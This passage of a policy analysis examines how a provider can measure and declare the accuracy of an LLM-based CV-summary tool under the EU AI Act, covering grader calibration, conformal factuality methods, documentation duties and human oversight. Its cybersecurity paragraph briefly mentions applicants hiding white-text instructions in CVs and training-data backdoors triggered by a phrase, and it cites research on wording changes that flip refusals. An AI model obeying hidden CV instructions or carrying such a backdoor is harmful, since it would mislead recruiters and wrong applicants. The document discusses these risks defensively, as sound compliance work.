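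The more accurate the tool, the more the grader's false alarms affect the measured error rate. When nearly all summaries are correct, wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false alarms than there are real errors. The company therefore has to measure how often the grader is wrong by having people check a calibration set of summaries that the grader has also marked.

Lee and colleagues give an interval for the true error rate that includes the uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test set. Suppose the grader flagged 80 of 100 faulty summaries and 10 of 1,000 correct ones in the calibration set, then flagged 20 of 1,000 test summaries. By their formula, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 2.8%. Grading millions more summaries by machine would narrow it only to about 0.3% to 2.0%, because the uncertainty about the grader's accuracy would remain. So a claim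 of one error in a thousand still requires a lot of human checking, even with automated grading.

They also argue that the correction stays valid when the test set differs from the calibration set, as long as the grader's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested whether that condition holds when the answers come from different models. Fiedler measured grader quality by s − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B.

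With such a grader, a correction measured on one model can make the estimate for another model worse. In the biology test, using the same correction for both models reversed which one seemed more accurate, and the result looked statistically convincing. The graders were more consistent on mathematics questions. The software company should therefore calibrate its grader on summaries from its own tool, and discard any grader for which s − f is small. These were fairly small models, and a stronger grader may well do better, but the company would still have to check.

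### Leaked tests and altered prompts

A test also loses its value if the answers were used to build the system. A language model's training data may include a public collection of CVs and their summaries. The software company can cause the same problem by adjusting the tool's instructions until it does well on the test CVs. The error rate measured on those CVs is then too low, and no confidence interval corrects for it. The company needs CVs that it has never published or used in development, and it can rely on that set only once.

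Small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour too. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites an earlier paper, which Perl co-wrote, on requests for harmful content. Minor changes in syntax made leading models switch between refusing and complying in 5% to 20% of cases. Those results don't measure factual errors, but they are a reason to test the CV tool with more than one wording. If recruiters can edit the job advertisement or add their own instructions, the test has to sample from what they actually type, or it will measure the tool only as its developers use it.

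### Rare and severe errors

A single error rate treats a slightly wrong job title and an invented dismissal for fraud as one error each. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and the obvious way to combine them is to multiply:

expected risk = sum of (probability × severity) over all possible harms

If a wrong job title has severity 1 and occurs in one summary in 100, it adds 0.01 to the total. An invented dismissal also adds 0.01 if it has severity 1,000 and occurs in one summary in 100,000. Gil Gasiola and colleagues object that this method can rate a system as low-risk even though it sometimes causes extreme harm. They read the Act as implying that assessors look at severity first and only then at probability. The software company would then start by listing the errors that could harm an applicant most, and set a separate limit for each.

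Ordinary testing can't show at a reasonable price that such an error is rarer than one in 100,000. But if the error is easy to search for, the company can reduce the human work. It could run the tool on 150,000 CVs, which takes only computing time, and search the summaries for any mention of a dismissal. If 300 summaries mention one, people need to check only those. If all 300 mentions are true and the search missed none, the upper bound for invented dismissals is 3/150,000, or one in 50,000.

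*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on AI agents, describes a related technique called multilevel splitting. It estimates the probability of a rare event from the probabilities of the steps that lead to it, each of which is common enough to measure. For the CV tool, the company can more simply block any statement about a dismissal unless the word or a synonym appears in the CV.

### Withholding the least certain summaries

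Besides measuring the error rate, the company can lower it by having the tool abstain when its confidence is too low, so that it shows no summary and sends the recruiter to the CV. The confidence score might come from the model itself or from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The score needn't be accurate, because the company checks on real cases how many errors get past each threshold.

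Suppose the company wants the upper bound for displayed summaries to be below 1%. It fixes a list of thresholds in advance, tests the strictest one first and stops at the first that fails. This order, known as fixed-sequence testing, keeps the chance of accepting any bad threshold at 5%. With 1,000 test CVs, the results might look like this:

| Minimum confidence | Summaries shown | Summaries with an error | 95% upper bound |
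|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 1 | 0.79% |
| 0.95 | 800 | 3 | 0.97% |
| 0.90 | 900 | 6 | 1.3% |

The company would choose 0.95, and recruiters would have to read a fifth of the CVs themselves. The guarantee is easy to explain to a bank, but it again depends on the mix of CVs staying the same. Recruiters would also read more of the unusual CVs. That may help those applicants, since a person reads their whole file, or harm them, if busy recruiters put aside CVs that have no summary.

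### Deleting doubtful claims

Withholding a whole summary because of one doubtful date is wasteful. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed deleting only the doubtful claims. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns any confidence score into a guarantee by comparing it with past cases. For the CV tool it would work as follows:

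1. The company collects n calibration CVs. A language model splits each summary into separate claims, a scoring method rates how likely each claim is to be true, and people check every claim.
2. For each CV, the company finds the lowest threshold above which all remaining claims are true.
3. It sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of faulty summaries it will tolerate.
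4. In use, the tool deletes every claim that scores below this threshold and joins the rest into a summary.

With 99 calibration CVs and α = 10%, the company uses the 90th-lowest threshold. A new CV's threshold is unknown, but it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the others. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is no higher than the company's threshold, in which case every claim left in the summary is true.

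The proof doesn't depend on how the language model works or how good the scores are; bad scores only make the tool delete more true claims. It requires the calibration CVs and the new CV to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix in no particular order. With n calibration CVs, the guarantee can't be stricter than α = 1/(n + 1), so promising at most one faulty summary in a thousand requires at least 999 CVs in which people have checked every claim.

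Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, now an old model, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. Without filtering, fewer than a third of its short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of all claims. On everyday search questions, filtering raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain while removing about a tenth of the claims.

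The promised level holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but a company has only one. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, the result had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A larger calibration set would reduce this variation. For a declaration of conformity, the company should therefore also test the finished tool on fresh CVs and calculate an ordinary upper bound on its error rate.

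### What later versions of the method changed

Deleting one claim can leave another without support. If a summary gives the dates of two jobs and a total of seven years' experience, removing the dates of one job makes the total hard to follow. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to reasoning in which claims depend on earlier claims.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses between complete answers instead of editing one. For each question, the language model writes 20 answers. The system multiplies the confidence scores of the claims in each answer and discards every answer whose product falls below a cut-off. It then picks at random from the surviving answers and a prepared refusal, which always counts as factual. A calibration step sets the cut-off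 so that the expected share of faulty answers is at most α, again assuming exchangeable questions.

In the experiments, the refusal had a fixed starting weight of 10%. If all 20 answers survive, the system refuses 10% of the time. If only one survives, it refuses about 69% of the time, and if none does, it always refuses. The method therefore refuses more often on hard questions.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared this with Mohri and Hashimoto's method on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Both met their targets. On mathematics, deleting claims often left answers incomplete once the target reached 60%, while choosing between whole answers kept more of them complete. On biographies, the answers the new method gave were more complete and helpful. But when refusals were also counted, the grading model rated the older method higher, because it scored a heavily shortened biography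 above none at all. Excluding refusals, the new method's answers were also slightly less likely to be entirely free of false claims.

A recruiter might not prefer the outputs that the grading model scores higher. She can't tell a shortened summary that omits a degree from a summary of a CV without one, whereas if the tool refuses to answer, she checks the CV herself. If the company does delete claims, the tool should at least show where.

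### Checking claims against the CV

The CV tool has an advantage over a model that writes biographies from memory because it can compare every claim with a document. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied claim deletion in systems of this kind, which use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to find relevant text and give it to the model along with the question. They assumed that retrieval always found the right text, which is realistic for a tool that receives the CV directly.

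Giving the model source text improved answers for models of every size tested, but retrieval alone provides no statistical guarantee. The next step is to check whether the source text supports each claim. Small entailment models, which judge whether one passage follows from another, did this at least as well as large language models that rated their own confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation. A strict version accepts a claim only if at least one sentence in the source text supports it and none contradicts it.

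A software company can run such a check on every claim. The tool could cite the line in the CV that supports each statement, ordinary software could confirm that the line exists, and an entailment model could assess whether it supports the statement. But the strict version would reject some true claims that no single sentence supports, such as a total of seven years' experience worked out from three jobs. The entailment model also makes mistakes, so the company would still have to calibrate the threshold or measure the remaining error rate.

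Chen and colleagues also found serious weaknesses in the guarantee. An empty answer counts as factual, so a system can meet its target by deleting everything. If the target is 90% and the tool leaves 60% of summaries blank, up to 10% of all summaries may still contain an error, which is a quarter of the ones a recruiter can read. Chen and colleagues therefore report the share of answers that aren't empty and, separately, the accuracy of those answers. A bank should ask for both figures.

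The guarantee also failed when the inputs changed. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the test claims from another model, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share dropped sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration data brought it back to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty. Conformal methods can therefore meet a stated error rate by withholding text, but only while the calibration cases resemble the cases in use, so they don't solve the problem of a changed mix of CVs.

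### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl want to make such statistical evidence a formal part of conformity assessment. Under their proposal, a competent authority first publishes the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs for which it must hold. The developer then runs a sampling test and receives a certificate only if the upper bound on the failure rate is below that limit. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the test and refute the certificate. This would be much better than a declaration whose threshold the provider chose.

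The testing method they propose, RoMA, which Levy helped develop, is less suitable for the CV tool. RoMA makes many small random changes to an input that the system handles correctly, and each time records the system's confidence in its highest-rated wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, RoMA calculates how often the system would choose a wrong answer. An extended version averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error.

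This measures whether a correct answer survives small disturbances, such as glare on a camera lens, but not how often the answer was wrong to begin with. A CV summary also has no fixed list of wrong answers to score. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption of a normal distribution often fails for language models when the disturbances are typing errors, and that the formal guarantee is then lost. In one comparison the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true value, but a single test result can't replace the guarantee.

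The required samples can also be impossibly large. Their example is an automatic braking system with an aviation-style limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. They propose calculating how many samples the developer needs with Hoeffding's inequality, a very general bound on sampling error. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the formula gives more than two quintillion (2 × 10¹⁸). Even for the CV company's limit of 0.1%, at 95% confidence, it gives about 1.5 million, while the simple rule for independent cases requires 3,000 error-free summaries.

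An authority could keep the public threshold and replace RoMA with a count of errors in a random sample of CVs. Getting that sample is the harder problem, because the company has to complete its conformity assessment before it sells the tool, when no bank has used it and the CVs it will process don't yet exist as a group to sample from. The company can test the tool on CVs from other employers and report results for each kind of CV. But the first random sample of the bank's own applicants can come only after the bank starts using the tool on them.

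## Can the provider get the evidence it needs from the model's developer?

The software company can't sample the bank's applicants before it sells the tool, but the developer of the language model inside the tool has already tested the model on many tasks, knows what went into its training and hears about its mistakes from other customers. Some of this information would help the company decide which CVs to test and what accuracy to declare. The Act gives the company a right to part of it, and the company has to negotiate for the rest.

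### Two files about one model

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep two sets of documentation. The fuller set, described in Annex XI, goes to the AI Office and the national authorities only on request. The shorter set, described in Annex XII, is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The developer must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

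The table compares the list in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* with the one in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. The last column marks what the software company would need in order to support an accuracy claim for the CV tool.

| Information about the model | Annex XI, for authorities | Annex XII, for companies building on the model | Needed for an accuracy claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
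| Intended tasks and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, to confirm that the developer permits recruitment |
| Maximum input size | No | Yes | Yes, to know whether a long CV fits |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training, validation and test data | Type, origin, curation, amount, main characteristics and checks for bias | Type, origin and curation | Helpful, for choosing which kinds of CV to test |
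| Design choices and what the training optimises for | Yes | No | Helpful, for explaining errors |
| Computing power and energy used in training | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluation methods and results | Listed only for models with systemic risk | No | Helpful, if the tests resemble the tool's task |
| Error rates by task, language or type of document | Not listed separately | No | Yes, though the company can measure them itself |

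(Models with systemic risk are those whose capabilities are so advanced that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. They have extra duties.)

Article 53 requires every developer to include evaluation results in its fuller file, although Annex XI details them only for models with systemic risk. Annex XII doesn't mention evaluation results, so a developer could complete every item in it without giving the software company any figure for how often the model is wrong.

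Both lists are minimums, though. The shorter file must also give companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. Recital 101 gives the same reason for the duty. If the developer knows that its model confuses dates in long documents, the software company can argue that leaving this out of the file breaches Article 53.

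That argument is strong for known weaknesses but weaker for detailed test results. The duty is subject to the protection of the developer's intellectual property rights, confidential business information and trade secrets. CERRE notes that suppliers may consider performance figures commercially sensitive.

An authority that investigates the CV tool can see more than the company that made it. Under the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025), a national authority can ask the AI Office to obtain items from the model developer's documentation, including for checks on high-risk systems whose provider did not develop the model. The authority may request only what is strictly necessary and must keep it confidential. An inspector may later question the software company's declaration using information the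 company did not have when it signed.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with Article 53 until a harmonised standard is available. Developers that don't sign it must show by other adequate means that they comply.

The Code's Model Documentation Form combines the items from both annexes and shows who may receive each one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories commit to keeping their documentation current and to answering requests from companies that need more information to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. The software company could make such a request to find out how the model performs on long documents. But it would have to explain why it needs the answer, and the developer could still refuse to disclose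 trade secrets.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August. The Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on models, so the software company can report a developer that withholds the shorter file. Mätzler's firm represents model developers and describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

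### Open-source models

A developer doesn't have to produce either file if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), architecture and usage information, and releases the model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

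For accuracy, the software company may lose little by choosing such a model, because it can run the model on its own servers, keep the same version for years and test it as often as it can afford. But the company can't tell from the weights what the model learned from or which errors its developer knows about. Good documentation could provide both, and without it the company would have to discover every weakness itself.

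### The written agreement

The Act addresses these gaps mainly through a contract. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the supplies this covers, according to the AI Act Service Desk. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend cooperation duties to model developers.

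Article 25(4) exempts open-source tools and components but not open-source general-purpose models. The software company would therefore need a written agreement even for a model it had downloaded for free, from a developer that might not know the company existed. CERRE proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. That would spare the open-source developer from having to sign many contracts, but the software company would get no help from the developer under Article 25(4).

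A software company that rents a model often does so through a cloud service and has no contract with the developer. Article 25(4) could require the company to have an agreement with every supplier, including those further up the chain. CERRE considers this unworkable when a system combines many models and online services, and recommends passing information along existing contracts, from the developer to the cloud service to the software company. However, Article 25(4) barely specifies what the developer would owe the cloud service, so that depends on their contract.

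CERRE also lists what suppliers could share to help a provider meet the accuracy requirement in Article 15:

- the model's average performance, and how it varies between inputs, over time and between uses
- events that may make performance worse
- the procedures and metrics behind the figures, and how much testing the supplier did
- known errors and inconsistencies
- updates and patches when they become available

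This list would serve the software company much better than Annex XII, but it is only a proposal. A supplier would also have to meet a request only if the provider needs the information for a specific obligation. CERRE suggests that a provider should be able to ask for more when the supplied component has more influence on the system's risks. The CV tool's language model writes the summaries, so by this measure the software company could ask for a lot.

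Some information may be too sensitive to give to a customer. CERRE suggests that a developer could show it to an authority or a trusted private body instead. Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for either, though a contract could require the private body to check the information and report to the provider. Showing it only to an authority would do little for the CV tool's assessment, because the software company carries out that assessment alone.

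A court would probably protect a developer's trade secrets when a provider requests information under the written agreement required by Article 25(4). Article 25(5) expressly protects trade secrets only under paragraphs 2 and 3, but Recital 88, which CERRE cites, says that such cooperation should not compromise suppliers' trade secrets.

### Voluntary model terms

Large developers usually sell on standard terms, which a small software company has little power to change. The AI Office may therefore publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, which the European Commission's *Recital 90* also mentions. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that the Office had not done so when they wrote the paper. The Commission's guidelines on Article 25 were due in 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act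 with clear guidelines*.

Punzi and colleagues mention two existing sets of clauses as possible starting points. One comes from the EU's Community of Practice on Public Procurement of AI, which updated it in March 2025. It is for public organisations that buy AI systems, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, so it suits a city council buying a CV tool better than the software company buying access to a model. The other, SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), comes from a society for technology lawyers and has a section on third-party suppliers to providers. The software company could adapt these clauses, but the developer doesn't have to accept them.

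### A checklist for a bank's recruitment system

Punzi and colleagues also tried to work out what evidence a company in this position needs. Their case is a recruitment system closely resembling the CV tool. It uses another company's language model, without further training, to read CVs and job descriptions, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. Recruiters make the final decision. The researchers developed their toolkit with the compliance and software teams of a partner bank, and six of the fifteen authors work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

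The toolkit breaks down Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items, each with one to 22 guiding questions, for a total of 488. Developers answer the questions with evidence such as test results and risk analyses, and the compliance team uses the answers to judge whether the system satisfies each item.

The toolkit asks the company to state its accuracy threshold and explain how it chose it. If no recognised benchmark exists, the company has to justify its own. The toolkit also asks how the company will obtain the bought-in model's performance figures, and what technical measures and contract terms will keep the tool accurate enough for its purpose. A company that answered these questions honestly would notice if it had never counted the false statements in its summaries. But the toolkit doesn't specify what threshold would be acceptable or how many CVs to test.

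The researchers give examples of evidence for the scoring function and mark some of it as specific to open models:

| Subject | Evidence for any model | Further evidence for open models |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from scoring applicants | Tests with varied applicant profiles | Results on benchmark datasets |
| Assumptions about which parts of a CV predict job performance | Tests of how removing one part changes the score | Analysis of which parts influence the model most |
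| Help for recruiters in interpreting a score | Explanation methods applied to the system's output | Methods that use the model's internal representation of the text |
| Failures or changes in the bought-in model | Version control, fallback plans and monitoring for unusual output | Tests that detect worse performance after a model change |

The table overstates how much more a company can learn from an open model. Anyone with paid access to a closed model can also run a benchmark on it, or repeat a test before and after an update. Only methods that look inside the model need its weights, and those mainly help to explain a score. The company can count errors in the summaries with only the CVs and the tool's output.

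The paper's second main result is a legal analysis of the gaps that remain after a company has asked all these questions. The documentation in Annex XII is too general, the Code is voluntary and mostly follows the annexes, and trade secrets restrict disclosure further. Large developers have the know-how, testing resources and bargaining power, but the provider is still legally responsible for the conformity assessment. The gaps also affect applicants who ask for an explanation of a decision, and the bank, which has to oversee a tool that its supplier only partly understands.

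Punzi and colleagues describe Annex XII as a strict subset of Annex XI, which is almost right, but the maximum input size appears only in Annex XII. More importantly, they derived the gaps from legal texts and other research and don't report asking any developer for documents, so the paper doesn't show how often developers refuse or what they supply when a customer insists.

They also did not use the toolkit to assess a real recruitment system. They present a simplified example and leave user studies in real settings and consultation with applicants and civil society groups to future work. It is therefore unknown how long a company would need to answer the 488 questions, or whether two teams would reach the same verdict on the same system. The toolkit also leaves out Article 17, on quality management, so a provider that completes the whole checklist would still have to check compliance with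 that article separately under internal control.

### When fine-tuning makes the company a model developer

The software company could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. CERRE points out that a customer who does this through a cloud service may become the provider of the fine-tuned model. The company would then have duties under Article 53 as well as its duties for the CV tool.

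Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a model provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. These fixed values are useful because the developer has to give the original figure only to authorities.

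The threshold is very high for a company that wants better CV summaries. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens processed

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads. Suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold of one third is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The software company fine-tunes the model on 50,000 CVs with summaries, at 2,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. This takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, less than one ten-thousandth of the threshold. Even if the lower of the two fixed values applied, the company would use less than 1/200 of it.

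If a company did exceed the threshold, its duties as a model provider would cover only its modification. It would have to document the new training data and the changes it made, but wouldn't have to reconstruct the original developer's file.

The computing power used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of its effect on factual reliability. If the summaries in the 50,000 examples often include plausible details that the CVs don't contain, the model could learn to invent such details, even though the training used very little computing power. The original developer's test results would then be weak evidence of the modified model's reliability, yet the software company would not have to produce documentation as a model provider. It would still have to test the finished tool under the high-risk rules, but a company that fine-tuned a model for uses outside those rules would have no such duty.

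*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes a test that would partly solve this problem by combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases risks. Under its "federated compliance", the original developer and the company that modifies the model would share the compliance work, which makes sense because each has information the other lacks. But a risk assessment takes more judgement than a compute threshold, so a small company would find it harder to predict whether it would count as a model provider.

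### Is testing from outside enough?

Punzi and colleagues argue that access to more detailed information, such as the contents of Annex XI, would enable companies to take the measures the Act requires. Without it, they have less evidence with which to demonstrate conformity. A stronger version of this position would be that no provider can show conformity without seeing the model's internals and training data. CERRE, by contrast, says that a company can in principle test the finished system's performance independently, and that information from suppliers makes the job easier. (Apple and Microsoft, among others, supported or contributed to the project behind that paper, and large technology companies benefit from a narrow duty to share.)

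CERRE is right about the accuracy figure itself. A test with 3,000 error-free summaries supports the same claim whether the model is open or closed. Full access to the model wouldn't replace the test, because nobody can work out an error rate for CV summaries from a model's weights or a list of its training sources, and the developer has never seen the instructions and filters the software company added.

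Information from the developer is most useful for deciding what to test. Suppose the model often misreads two-column CVs in Greek, which make up 0.2% of applications. A random sample of 1,000 CVs would contain about two of them, and has a 14% chance of containing none. The company would probably see one or two errors and not notice the pattern. If the developer had told the company about the problem, the company could have collected 300 such CVs and measured the error rate properly, or had the tool refuse to summarise them. The overall accuracy figure would hardly change, but these applicants would be much better off.

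The provider may not need access to the model's training data. Article 10 sets quality requirements for the data used to train high-risk systems, which a provider can hardly verify for a model it buys. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), when a company develops a system without techniques that involve training a model, those requirements apply only to its test data. The toolkit seems to follow this reading, since its questions on data design and collection concern only test data. CERRE reads the Act more broadly and suggests that suppliers who train models should also describe their training, validation and test data to the provider. The wording allows both readings, because the software company trains nothing itself but its tool depends entirely on a trained model.

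Outside testing is less adequate for cybersecurity, which Article 15 also covers. The software company can test whether applicants can manipulate the tool by hiding instructions in white text in their CVs. But it can't easily rule out that someone tampered with the model's training data so that the model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular phrase. A random sample of CVs is unlikely to contain that phrase, so the company has to rely on the developer's security to prevent such tampering.

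To assess accuracy, the company mainly needs a fixed version of the model, advance notice of changes, permission to run several thousand tests, and a list of known failure modes. None of these involves trade secrets. Article 25(2) now guarantees similar help to a company that takes over another's system, but Article 25(4) doesn't list these kinds of help, so a company that buys a model has to negotiate for them. If the developer refuses, the company can switch to an open model, which it can keep unchanged and test freely, but it may have to find the failure modes on its own.

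## Can instructions for use and human oversight make up for the errors that remain?

Suppose the software company has tested its CV tool, fixed what it could and still finds a false statement in 2% of the summaries. The company may sell the tool if that level of accuracy is appropriate, but it has to tell the bank about the remaining errors and design the tool so that people can catch them. Both safeguards depend on a recruiter checking the summaries while working through eighty applications.

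### What the company must tell the bank

Instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, they have to cover, among other things:

- the tool's intended purpose
- the level of accuracy that the company has tested and that the bank can expect, with the metrics behind it
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may change that level, such as scanned documents
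- circumstances of normal use or foreseeable misuse that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
- where appropriate, performance for specific people or groups, and specifications for the input data
- the human oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output

Article 15(3) repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels and metrics. Neither article requires the company to state how many CVs it tested, how uncertain the result is or whether it counted omissions. The company could declare only how often the tool's shortlists match those of experienced recruiters, since that is also an accuracy level with a metric.

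An authority could object that such instructions are incomplete. Under Recital 72 (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* page), deployers should be able to understand a system's strengths and limitations. The recruitment toolkit by Punzi and colleagues includes a question on whether the instructions cover the limits of the input and test data, because a CV's format, language or template can affect the result. According to the final text of the July amendments from the Council of the European Union (2026), the Commission still has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. Those guidelines may settle how much detail is enough.

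### A sample accuracy statement

With invented figures, a candid statement for the CV tool might read:

> We tested the tool on 1,000 CVs chosen at random from applications to six European employers. Two people compared each summary with the CV. In 20 summaries (2%), at least one statement was false or unsupported by the CV. The 95% upper confidence bound is 2.9%. In a separate test of 300 scanned CVs, 30 summaries (10%) contained such an error, with an upper bound of 13.3%. We did not count omissions, and we tested only CVs in English, French and German. Before you reject an applicant, check your reasons against the CV.

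If the bank's applicants resemble those in the test, a recruiter can infer that probably fewer than three summaries in a hundred contain a false statement. She should expect one or two faulty summaries among her eighty, and the chance of at least one is about 80%. She also learns that she should read scanned CVs herself.

She can't infer which summaries are wrong, or how badly. She learns nothing about the ranking, and nothing about what the summaries leave out.

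The recruiter might also take the 98% figure to mean that any given statement is at least 98% likely to be true, which is wrong for rare facts. Suppose one CV in 1,000 mentions a dismissal, and the tool also invents a dismissal in one summary in 1,000. In 10,000 summaries, about ten dismissals are real and ten are invented. When the recruiter reads that an applicant lost a job for misconduct, the chance that this is true is about 50%, even though 98% of the summaries contain no error. Good instructions would list the rare, damaging statements that she should always check.

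### Oversight as a design requirement

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it.

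They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. A warning on the screen might satisfy this modest duty, but a recruiter who has read the warning can still accept a false summary. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of writing this psychological concept into a statute. They point to the uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers and to the difficulty of enforcing a duty of awareness. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They seem right about context at least, since the software company can't decide how many applications the bank gives each recruiter per day.

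The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification that does not apply to recruitment. Two competent people must each verify a match before a deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

### What the bank has to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the bank must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. But the bank remains free to organise its own staff, so it can allow two minutes per summary even if the provider recommends ten.

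Financial institutions also have a special monitoring rule, under which they fulfil the duty to monitor a high-risk system if they comply with the internal governance rules of financial services law. This covers any high-risk system they use, so it would include a bank's CV tool. But the governance rules deal with how a bank runs itself, and they may well not lead anyone to count mistakes in CV summaries.

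The July 2026 amendments also softened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy, but the Council of the European Union's text adds that they don't have to guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may harm, how oversight will work, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 27* page. An ordinary private bank must therefore assess its credit-scoring system but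 probably not its CV tool, although a city council using the same CV tool must assess it.

### The applicant as a last check

People are best placed to notice false statements about their own careers. Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of an Annex III system can demand an explanation from the deployer. The explanation must cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. If a bank tells an applicant that it rejected her for having less than three years' experience, and she has five, she can see the error.

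That depends on the explanation being specific. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A letter saying that a recruiter considered an AI-generated summary and found stronger candidates would not enable this. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that the right to explanation will have limited practical effect, partly because data protection law already contains an equivalent right. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law grants the right.

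It is also unclear whether applicants can use the Article 86 right yet. The July amendments postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a bank could tell an applicant today that no tool is legally high-risk until December 2027.

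Even when the right to an explanation works, it exposes errors only after the decision, and people have reason to use it only when the decision goes against them. If a hiring tool credits an applicant with a degree she doesn't have and she gets an interview as a result, she has no reason to ask for an explanation.

### How many errors are left after review?

At an error rate of 2%, 10,000 summaries include 200 with an error. A reviewer who catches half of them leaves 100. But a reviewer can also "correct" summaries that were right, for instance by misreading a date in the CV. If *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct summaries the reviewer wrongly changes, then:

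error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

| Errors caught | Correct summaries wrongly changed | Old errors left | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 49 | 149 |
| 50% | 1% | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 90% | 1% | 20 | 98 | 118 |

In the third row, the review achieves almost nothing. The margin for reviewer mistakes shrinks as the tool improves. With a tool that has an error rate of 0.2%, a reviewer who catches half the errors does more harm than good if she spoils more than one correct summary in a thousand.

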